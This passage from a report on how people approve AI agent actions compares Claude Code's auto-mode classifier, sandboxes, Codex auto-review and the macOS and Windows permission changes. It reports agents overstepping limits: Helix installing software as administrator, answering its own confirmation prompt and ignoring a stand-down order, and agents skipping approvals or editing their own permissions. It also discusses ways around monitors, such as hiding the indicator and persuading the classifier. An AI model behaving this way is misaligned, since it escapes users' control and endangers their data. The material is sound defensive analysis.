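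The study also compares the check with the average tester rather than a careful one. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, handing approval to software is "arguably a regression". The August experiment doesn't contradict this, but it suggests that careful reviewers are rare, at least among people hired for an afternoon to work on someone else's code.

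### What developers report about their own approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, run by university researchers who don't sell an agent. It covered seven types of action, and 64% of respondents said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools.

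Developers who review code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who thoroughly review most or all of the code their agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This resembles the gap between plans and prompts in Claude Code. Developers check what an agent proposes to build more closely than what it does to the computer along the way, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

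Respondents most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a poor approach (54%) or was changing more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The difference may simply be because agents misunderstand tasks more often than they propose dangerous commands.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of people who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the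 seven types of action. These findings don't show that awareness causes carelessness, but they suggest that a publicity campaign about agent accidents would be a weak remedy.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found more variation in how people treat different requests. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access.

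If these answers are accurate, an overall approval rate is a poor predictor of how developers respond when an agent asks for administrator rights. A developer could approve a hundred harmless file reads and still stop at a sudo command. Several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed also said they pay less attention when the agent is working in a sandbox. That is sensible, since attention is limited, but it is another reason to doubt that Anthropic's testers behaved as they would outside the test.

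Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents developers in general. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. People tend to overstate how careful they are about security, so their actual behavior is probably somewhat less careful than reported. A person who intends to refuse every sudo command may still overlook one among fifty other prompts.

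#### People who catch the agent

Supervision sometimes works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that operate the screen, on pages with dark patterns, which are designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They avoided it by being cautious, often ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping part of the terms and conditions.

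These participants were watching an agent work and could stop it at any point, whereas a developer who answers a prompt in the middle of other work has a yes-or-no question and one line of text. Even so, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and a live view of the screen beside it, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. If people miss actions in a study, someone who has left an agent running for an hour will miss them more often.

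### Approving access without foreseeing its use

A user can also understand a prompt correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described approving an action and then having the agent do something unexpected. In their survey, 62.6% of respondents said they had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

Phone applications surprised people in this way too, but a weather application does roughly the same thing every day. An agent's next action depends on what its user asks, what it reads and what goes wrong during the task. Its developer can't list in advance what it will do with a permission, so users can't learn this from the permission prompt.

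Read-only requests are a good example. In the survey, 98.1% of respondents said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That makes sense if they are worried about damage, since reading a file leaves it unchanged, but Aten accused Muse only of reading his messages. Most respondents also said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or email and other personal information (58.9%). It is hard to reconcile this with a general preference for read-only access unless the prompt makes clear which files the agent will read, and Full Disk Access covers all of them.

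The rules that Claude Code users write for themselves have a similar problem. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules approve any program written in a language such as Python. A user may add one only because the agent keeps asking to run the project's tests. But a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can do, so Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to approving every command. Whether the user has misunderstood the rule or failed to foresee how the agent will use it is perhaps a matter of definition.

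An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, gives little support to the idea that people decide better in advance than in a hurry. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each action, leaving the review to a model, or writing their own policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

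Participants found it hard to say beforehand what they would object to, and then did not object during the task. Like Anthropic's experiment, this was a simulation, and the participants' own files were not at risk. But it tested the whole process that agent software relies on, in which a person sets some limits, answers prompts about the rest and remains responsible for the result.

Paying attention to the prompt can help even less when a permission outlasts the task. Someone who turns on Full Disk Access for ChatGPT's Messages plugin can't know which files the agent will open next month, because they haven't yet given it next month's tasks.

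## What makes an approval prompt work better, and what have Apple and Microsoft changed?

Users can't know from a prompt what an agent will do with its access next month, but designers can limit the damage from a careless or mistaken approval by choosing when the prompt appears, how much the approval covers and how long it lasts. In the autumn of 2026, Apple redesigned some of its permission prompts with agents in mind, a year after Microsoft corrected an early design for agents in Windows.

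### When to ask, and how much one answer covers

Felt and colleagues found that few of the Android users they observed looked at the permission list, which appeared before the application's first use. People have more information for judging a request if it appears when the application first needs the resource. If a map application requests the phone's location just after someone taps a button to find the nearest station, the reason is obvious.

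Asking at the moment of use works less well with agents, because the model chooses the step that triggers the prompt, perhaps twenty minutes after the user left the room. Refusing may also waste the work done so far, which gives the user a reason to approve. It is still better than asking during set-up, but the harness should let the agent carry on with the rest of the task after a refusal. Full Disk Access has the same weakness as the old Android list, because the user has to decide in the settings beforehand.

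A mistaken approval affects only one action if the user allows it once, but it becomes a standing permission if the user chooses to always allow it. Asking each time means more prompts, and people pay less attention to prompts they see repeatedly. With macOS Sequoia in 2024, Apple made users reconfirm screen recording every week, according to Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac, quoted by Tsai. Lovejoy urged Apple not to do the same with Full Disk Access. A permission that expires at the end of a task or after a set period is a reasonable compromise, and Muse reportedly lets users set both kinds of limit.

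Approving a whole plan takes one decision instead of dozens. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they probably read the plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent that drew up a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The collaboration could work well if the plan was good and people stayed involved during execution, but participants easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible.

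An approved plan protects the user only if some program compares each later step with it. Suppose Helix had shown Cuadros a plan to add some skills, and Cuadros had agreed. Without such a comparison, Helix could still have tried to install a cloud provider's software as administrator. A harness that had recorded the plan could have stopped Helix at the first step outside it and asked Cuadros again. The user would then see few prompts, each about a real change in what the agent was doing.

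### What the prompt should tell people

Most prompts name a resource, such as the Documents folder, and leave the user to work out what an application could do with it. Stating the consequence should help people who read prompts but misunderstand them, but wording that is too general can mislead them, as Android's "Services that cost you money" did.

Harbach and colleagues (2014), in *Using Personal Examples to Improve Risk Communication*, showed people examples of their own data that an Android application could access before they installed it. Participants then made more privacy-conscious choices about what to install. The examples also made them uneasy, which the researchers thought helped them pay attention.

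It matters who writes the explanation. On an iPhone, a developer can add a sentence to a permission prompt about why the app is requesting access. Tan and colleagues (2014) surveyed 772 smartphone users about such prompts and found that people were more likely to approve requests that came with an explanation. That is fine if the explanation is true, but a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any request, so letting the agent explain itself could raise approvals of bad requests along with good ones.

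Designers can also slow people down. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky choice to draw attention to important information. In one experiment, participants first got used to a dialog whose highlighted field contained nothing useful, and then critical information appeared in that field. People who saw the blocking versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary dialog. This result is encouraging for rare, serious requests, but people wouldn't tolerate the delay on each of the dozens of prompts in a coding session.

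### Showing afterwards what an app used

A record of how a permission was used helps people who approved a reasonable request and were later surprised. Almuhimedi and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, gave Android users a tool for managing permissions and later sent them messages about how often their apps had collected sensitive data. Although participants had already had the tool for a week, 95% of them reviewed their permissions after these messages, and 58% restricted some of them further. The study was small, but the result makes sense, since people couldn't have learned from the original prompt how often an app would access their data.

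Phones now keep records of this kind. Android 12 (2021) added a dashboard showing recent use of the camera, microphone and location, and the iPhone has an App Privacy Report. macOS has nothing comparable for Full Disk Access. Tsai gives the example of an app that asks for this access to read mail and then tampers with the user's backups, and the user would have no way of noticing.

A Mac's settings don't list every approval the user has given. The Eclectic Light Company found that in macOS 26, an app needs the user's consent to list the contents of iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, but this consent doesn't appear in the settings. There seemed to be no way to withdraw it, so it apparently lasts indefinitely.

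A raw list of everything an agent accessed would be very long. A short summary of the accesses during each task, compiled from the operating system's log rather than written by the model, would be easier to check. It can't retrieve data that has already left the computer, but it would have shown Aten whether Muse had opened the Messages database.

### Keeping the model out of the prompt

If the model decides when to request approval, it may not request it at all, as Zhang and colleagues found in most of their runs. If it also writes the text of the request, it controls what the user learns. An agent that can operate the screen or pass options to an installer may be able to answer the request itself. Helix did roughly this when it repeated an installation without the confirmation that a person was expected to give.

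A separate program should therefore show the prompt. It should see each action before it happens, describe the action based on the command itself, and accept an answer only from the user. Windows partly does this with User Account Control's dimmed screen.

Meta's Sentinel, the program that supervises Muse, applies the idea inside the agent's own software. Sentinel decides which actions to refer to the user, so Muse does not have to recognize when an action needs approval. If Muse tries to install something because of an enthusiastic article, the installation still has to get past Sentinel, which Muse does not control.

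How well this works depends on what information Sentinel uses. When Muse tries to send an email, Sentinel could judge the request by the recipient, text and attachment, and show these to the user. Or it could rely on Muse's explanation of why the email is needed, and so might repeat Muse's mistake in a more official-looking window. The public descriptions don't make clear which is closer to what Sentinel does.

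Even a completely separate Sentinel would apply rules that Meta wrote and settings that Meta stores. If the Messages connector in Aten's copy of Muse turned on by itself, which is one reading of the dispute, a supervisor that relied on that setting would have let Muse read the messages. A prompt from the operating system adds a check by a company that did not build the agent. This is an advantage on a Mac, although Apple has its own agent, Siri.

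### Tighter defaults in macOS 27

In macOS 27, Apple replaced some approval prompts with automatic refusals. Earlier versions asked the user when an app tried to read data belonging to another developer's app. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that the new version refuses such access unless the user allows it in Privacy & Security. Apps from the same developer can still share data.

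This seems a good tradeoff, because few legitimate apps need the access and few users could judge the request. But the refused program gets what looks like a missing file, so an agent may treat the refusal as an error to work around instead of stopping to ask.

The new protection for apps' data folders, which blocked Terminal from opening Firefox's folder, covers only apps that Apple chose. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that Terminal could still open the neighboring folder of MacPass, a password manager. Apple can apparently update the list of protected apps without releasing a new version of macOS. Readers objected that Firefox keeps files in its folder for people to edit by hand, and that users can't opt out of the protection.

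In August 2026, during testing of macOS 27, dmccluskey (2026), in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*, reported new prompts called "Device Control and Data Access" and could find no way to manage them centrally. The name seems to cover roughly what macOS used to call Accessibility. In macOS 27.2, Apple explained that an app with this access can send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app (quoted in Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). Users can learn much more about what they are granting from that description than from the name "Accessibility", which suggests a setting such as larger type. But a single switch still granted all of these abilities together.

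macOS 27.0 also removed administrators' ability to grant an app the Accessibility permission on all their Macs through a configuration profile. An Apple engineer confirms the change in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, and points administrators to a newer management system.

### From the October warning to the new dialogs

On 2 October, soon after the dispute over Muse, Apple promised controls on Full Disk Access that would require "very explicit user action". Its announcement, which Heer reproduces in full, presents the permission as a way to let backup apps work. Apple complained that some developers were using it to reach mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this, and added that access to messages also affects the people users exchange them with. It argued that the risk would grow as agents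 became more capable and autonomous. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple gave no date or details.

More kinds of apps need Full Disk Access than Apple assumed. Tsai uses it in all but one of his own apps, usually to work around a missing or broken interface in macOS. His spam filter needs the user's mail, not their messages or browsing history, but Full Disk Access was the only permission he could request.

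Six weeks later, on 16 November, the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3 showed what Apple had meant. Apple split Device Control and Data Access into two settings, Accessibility and System & App Protection Override. Accessibility is now for assistive technology, while other programs that control apps, including agents that click and type, need the new System & App Protection Override permission. The user can choose which apps an agent may control with this permission. According to Hackett, a user could let an app control Mail but not Messages.

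Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, describes two further additions. Users can require an app to ask each time it needs access, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is using the new permission to control another. Pogorelec doesn't specify whether "each time" means each session or each action. An agent may click hundreds of times in one task, so the first option is usable only if "each time" means something closer to each session.

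Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, went through the new procedure for Full Disk Access. The user clicks a plus button in the settings and finds the app on the disk. A dialog then offers "Choose Folders" as its default button. Someone who wants to give the app everything has to do the following instead:

1. Click "Bypass System Protections".
2. Click a separate red OK button for each type of data that the app could reach.
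3. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which becomes available only after all the red buttons.
4. Enter a password and confirm the change.

Afterwards the settings keep showing a red warning sign beside the app.

The dialog for System & App Protection Override is similar. Its confirmations include "Browse As You on Websites" and "Monitor Everything You Do", which describe consequences, whereas the old settings named a technical feature. According to Apple's support page, quoted in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026), an app with the unrestricted version can see every window, even in the background, and capture every keystroke.

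| Setting in macOS 27.3 beta 2 | Narrow choice | Broad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Protected folders that the user picks | Nearly all of the user's data |
| System & App Protection Override | Control of apps that the user picks | Control of the whole Mac and every app |

The research on prompts mostly supports this design. A user who accepts the default now grants access to one or two folders, whereas the old switch granted access to the whole disk. The blocked final button resembles the dialogs that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found effective. The row of identical red buttons is less promising, because people may click the last few without reading them, as they do with repeated warnings. Nobody seems to have tested whether these dialogs change what Mac users choose.

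### Private Folders

Apple sent the third beta to developers on 30 November and, as MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reports, to public testers the next day. On 3 December an X user posted pictures of another new feature, Private Folders, which Neto (2026) describes in *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*. When an app asks to enter the protected folder for Mail or Messages, a dialog explains that the app is asking to bypass the system's protections and could read, delete, change and export everything inside. The dialog also shows the number of emails or messages in the folder and the date of the oldest, and warns that future messages will be accessible too. Network drives and removable disks have their own prompts.

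The count applies the same idea as Harbach and colleagues' examples. "Messages" is abstract, but a count of tens of thousands of messages going back ten years is likely to make someone stop. The reminder about future messages addresses the common misunderstanding that an approval covers only what exists today.

With Private Folders, ChatGPT's Messages plugin could request access to the Messages folder without also getting access to the user's mail, backups and browsing history. The permission would still cover every conversation and remain in place after the task ends.

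Apple had not released macOS 27.3 by 6 December, so anyone without a test version still had the older, broader switches. MacRumors expected the release that month (*macOS 27.3 Includes an Important Security Fix*, 2026), and Neto warns that Private Folders may change before the release.

### Who is exempt

The new dialogs appear only for new requests. Apple has left all existing permissions in force, so a user who gave Muse or ChatGPT Full Disk Access in September will not see the red buttons after updating. Terminal also keeps any access it already had, and agents started from Terminal will still inherit it. To benefit from the change, these users have to turn the permission off and approve a smaller set of folders.

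Apple also exempts certain kinds of app. Developers of backup software that uses Full Disk Access, and of assistive technology that uses Accessibility, can apply for an entitlement, a special right that Apple issues to an app. With it, new users get the same experience as before macOS 27.3. According to Pogorelec, apps that Apple already knows keep their existing behaviour for now, even without the entitlement. Dave Nanian, who develops the backup app SuperDuper, likewise found that it still worked.

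These exemptions are sensible, since a backup should include the user's mail, and a person who cannot use a mouse should not have to get through a series of warnings to control the computer. But the exemptions make the permission system depend partly on Apple's judgment about what an app is for. It isn't clear how Apple would classify an agent that can serve as assistive technology for one user and as an office assistant for another.

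### Objections and replies

Tsai's main objection to the second beta was that the new procedure gave an app no way to specify which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had chosen. The developer still had to write instructions and send the user to the settings, and the process now had more steps. Apple had also made apps harder to add to the list. They no longer appeared there automatically, and users could no longer drag them in. Chawake (2026), in *macOS could make Full Disk Access harder for apps to get*, had anticipated the first of these changes from code in a test version.

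In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, another thread on Apple's forum, the maker of a backup app asks how to check whether the app has this permission before starting a backup. An Apple engineer replies that there is no general way to do so. An app that can't tell whether it already has access is likely to ask again, which adds to the needless requests that people learn to ignore.

It also makes the user rely on what the developer tells them. Apple's support page advises people who don't know which folders to choose to contact the developer. Muse's developer is Meta, so its users would be asking the company that receives the access how much access to give. Jason Anthony Guy, whom Tsai quotes, expects Apple to add a standard place for the app's reason later. This would put the reason next to Apple's own warning, but Tan and colleagues' findings suggest that it would also lead more users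 to approve.

Private Folders may have addressed part of Tsai's complaint two weeks after he made it. Both Neto and Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describe apps as requesting particular folders. If that is right, an agent can request the Messages folder when it needs it, and macOS supplies the text of the prompt. Tsai's request for read-only access remains unmet, because an approved app can also change and delete the folder's contents. Read-only access would prevent much of the accidental damage agents could do, but it would not stop an app from uploading users' messages.

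Tsai was harsher in October, before the details were known. He suspected that a scarier warning would mainly shift blame from Apple to users, who want the agent to reach some protected data but have no way to share only that data. Letting users choose folders weakens this criticism considerably. John Gruber had feared that Apple would go too far, but he thought the changes gave users more control over their Macs and called the new design carefully considered.

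#### Too many warnings?

Early testers complained most about the menu bar indicator. Pogorelec reports that several found it stayed visible whenever an app used system-level control, and that they could not dismiss it. One was annoyed to see it for window managers, utilities that arrange windows on the screen, which the tester had approved long ago. This is more than an annoyance, because if a harmless utility keeps the indicator lit all day, the user can't tell from it when an agent starts controlling Mail.

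*System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) cites a 9to5Mac report that a Terminal command can hide the indicator. This helps the testers, but a program running commands under the same account could presumably hide it too, which would make the indicator a weak check on an agent with terminal access. Apple could avoid both problems by letting users silence the indicator for one app at a time, after entering a password.

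People who run agents unattended need fewer prompts, unlike the users Apple has in mind. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complained that users had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and that Apple had responded with more. He had a Mac with no personal data on it and still could not leave an agent to build apps there. His complaint is fair for that machine, where prompts have no data to protect and only delay the work, but it is a poor argument for fewer prompts on a laptop that holds someone's mail.

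#### The advantage to Siri

In October, Heer raised a different concern, that Apple would surely exempt Siri from the permission requests it requires of other companies' agents. Siri already has privileged access. In macOS 27, Siri and Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can reach an app unless the user excludes it, while other agents start with no access and have to ask for it. Heer does not think Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but he worries that a company that controls an operating system can use privacy to hold back competitors. He would prefer lawmakers to set such rules.

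Viticci has some sympathy for this argument. He notes that Siri has abilities comparable to Full Disk Access without going through the same procedure or appearing in the list of apps with that permission. But he views the new system favourably. He had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access, but experienced users can still grant it with a few more clicks, and everyone else can now limit an agent to certain folders. He expects that some people who distrust Meta or OpenAI will now try their agents, provided those companies support the narrower settings.

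Viticci's condition is important because if an agent refuses to work until it has access to the whole disk, users can't really choose which folders to share, and those who want the agent will click through the warnings. Apple has told developers to make sure their apps work with limited access, but it has less power to enforce this on a Mac, because companies can distribute apps outside its store, as Meta does with Muse.

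Heer and Viticci are partly answering different questions. The new dialogs can be better for users than the old ones and still put Apple's competitors at a disadvantage. For someone trying to find out what can read their mail, the more immediate problem is that the list leaves out Siri.

### Microsoft's agent workspace

Microsoft first gave the agent its own account. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Huang, 2025), a post on the company's blog, and its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* describe the agent workspace, a preview feature for Windows 11. The agent uses its account in a separate session while the user keeps working in another. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

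Better prompts don't reduce the access an agent inherits from the user, but a separate account does. The agent starts with much less access, and Windows can apply its ordinary file permissions to it. Windows can also distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which would make an investigation like the one in Cincinnati easier.

Microsoft's original design lost much of this advantage because turning on the feature let agents read and change files in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For most people, those folders hold nearly all the files they would mind losing. One administrator's decision therefore replaced each user's consent to each agent.

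After public criticism, Microsoft revised the support page in December 2025. An agent in the preview now has to ask before it can use the six folders. For each agent, the user can always allow access, have Windows ask every time, or refuse. This brings the request closer to the moment when the agent uses the folders.

An agent in the workspace can still reach some things without a prompt, including folders that every account on the computer can read. The choice in that preview covers all six folders together, so a user who wants an agent to correct one spreadsheet in Documents also has to give it access to the family photographs.

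## Can software take over the job of approving?

Microsoft's separate account limits an agent without prompting the user, but Windows still has to ask the user about the six folders. Developers of coding agents have found two ways to ask users for approval less often. One is automated approval, in which software reviews actions in the user's place. The other is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, so most actions can run without review. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first as supervising what an agent does and the second as controlling what it is able to do.

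### What happens to a request in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented example of automated approval. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026, and interactive sessions now normally start in it. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews many of the actions that would otherwise need a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness takes each proposed action through these steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

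1. It looks for a matching rule. Users and administrators can write rules that always allow, always refuse or always ask about certain actions.
2. Without a matching rule, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder. The first time the agent tries to read something outside that folder, the harness asks the user.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and file changes elsewhere on the computer.
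4. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness tells the agent why, and the agent can look for a safer way to continue.

If users kept rules that approve any Python program, the first step would let those commands skip the classifier. When auto mode starts, the harness drops these broad rules and any that allow every shell command. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic admits that any list of rules to drop will be incomplete.

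The dropped rules return when the user leaves auto mode. If someone switches to manual approval to supervise a delicate step, a restored rule may therefore let the harness run Python programs without an approval prompt.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same material before deciding. It sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. In its tests, adding the agent's text and action results made the classifier worse at catching overeager behaviour. Showing it only the actions reduced the misses further, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

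Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order. By default, the agent may install packages already listed in the project's files, but it may not download a program and run it directly. Other rules cover searching for stored credentials and changing the agent's own permission settings. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch.

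These rules would probably have stopped Helix in Cincinnati, since "continué" named neither the skills nor the package it installed. But the order to stand down, which Atlas gave through shared files, might not have reached the classifier. The classifier takes account of limits that users state themselves, as long as the message remains in the session's record. In a long session, the harness condenses older messages, which can remove a limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always apply.

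Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and permission prompts return. It resumes if the user approves the action. Users cannot change these thresholds. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the March design ended the run when it reached a threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so the thresholds no longer stop an unattended run.

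### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published three tests in March:

| Material | Sample | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's ordinary use | 10,000 actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 actions | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

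The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions. But it also makes the classifier miss about nine of the 52 overeager actions, instead of the three or four that the first stage alone would have missed. Anthropic chose this balance because people would go back to running agents with no checks if the classifier kept blocking harmless work.

The 17% figure is the most relevant of these and also the least certain. With a sample of 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The current rate may also be different, because the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and Sonnet 5 is now the default.

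Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Helix made much the same mistake with "continué". Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

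*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the 253 state-changing actions that followed, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked. One reason is that many risky changes were edits to files in the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because these requests left out details the classifier needs. Still, it suggests that auto mode protects people much less when their instructions are vague.

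Some later evidence is more favourable. The safety company Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks matters most, because it means the classifier had not simply learned the examples Anthropic was given.

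The number of blocked actions is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of sessions with 25 actions each would include a denial even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. Interpreting Gusto's figure would require knowing how many of the denials were correct.

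### What a sandbox stops

The operating system enforces a sandbox while a command runs, so the limits hold regardless of what the model decided or who approved the command. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, and the list of internet addresses they may contact starts empty. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without the network limit, an agent could send the user's files elsewhere, and without the file limit, it could alter the system files that keep it confined.

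The sandbox also prevents commands from changing the files that hold Claude Code's permissions. This largely closes the fourth route to more access, in which an agent changes its own settings. Users cannot exempt individual files from this protection and can only lift it by turning off the file limits altogether.

Reading is much less restricted. By default, sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including stored credentials unless the user blocks access to them. On a Mac, a terminal's Full Disk Access would presumably still let the agent read the user's messages. The agent could not send them to an unapproved address from inside the sandbox, but their text would still go to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs.

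The sandbox applies to shell commands, but Claude Code's own file tools and some helper programs run outside it. To confine them all, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, but warns that even this does not protect a project folder that the agent is allowed to change.

A sandbox and the classifier complement each other. A sandbox has no information about what the user wanted, so it would let an agent delete a week's work in the project folder and block a harmless download. The classifier can stop the deletion because nobody asked for it, but it helps less when the user has unknowingly asked for something dangerous.

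Anthropic reports that permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% with the sandbox on. Those prompts disappeared because the sandbox made the actions less dangerous, which is a better reason to remove them than users being tired of answering them.

#### What it costs to set up

On a Mac, Claude Code uses a sandbox built into macOS. Linux users have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a new security profile. On Windows, the sandbox works only if the user runs Claude Code in a Linux environment. The sandbox is off by default, and if a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands unsandboxed. Administrators can prevent Claude Code from starting in that case.

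The sandbox's limits have exceptions. Most database tools cannot connect from inside the sandbox, even to an address the user has allowed, because they do not use the channel through which Claude Code checks connections. A user can exclude such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. Unless the user turns the option off, the agent may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user usually decides, and in auto mode the classifier does, so the sandbox's otherwise firm limits depend on judgment.

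Stronger isolation has its own drawbacks. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine, but the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent runs inside it. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software could not detect activity inside the virtual machine.

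#### Why installing software is difficult

An installer has to download the package, and it often writes to folders outside the project, such as a cache of earlier downloads. A sandbox restricts both. Anthropic names npm among the tools that may need wider write access. In Codex, package managers run under the same limits as any other command, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Installing a package for the whole system also requires administrator rights, which a sandbox does not supply.

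Users have to widen the sandbox to install software, and may never narrow it again. Adding one folder and one download site changes little, but excluding the package manager from the sandbox is a much bigger change, because packages' installation scripts would then run with the user's full access.

A more careful approach is to allow network access only for the installation. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent lists the addresses a command needs. If the classifier approves, the harness allows access to them for that command only.

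According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the version of Codex that runs on the company's servers installs the specified packages during a set-up phase with network access. It then removes any secrets the user supplied for that phase and, by default, runs the agent offline. This works well if the user knows beforehand what the project needs. It would not have suited Willison's agent, which decided partway through a task that it needed a package for taking screenshots.

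### How Codex divides the work

On a user's own computer, Codex relies on the sandbox first and asks for approval only at its edge:

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Network access for commands | No sandbox limit; the classifier reviews most requests | Off |
| File changes without approval | In the working folder | In the working folder |
| Who reviews other actions | The classifier | The user |

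OpenAI has also removed some of Codex's approval prompts for sandboxed commands. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI retired a policy under which Codex asked before every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox already restricted the command.

In Codex's optional counterpart to auto mode, a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer sees more than Claude Code's classifier, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more context but also exposes it to the agent's own account of what it is doing, which Anthropic chose to withhold from its classifier. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row,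 or ten among the last fifty reviews. Requests to operate a desktop application still go to the user.

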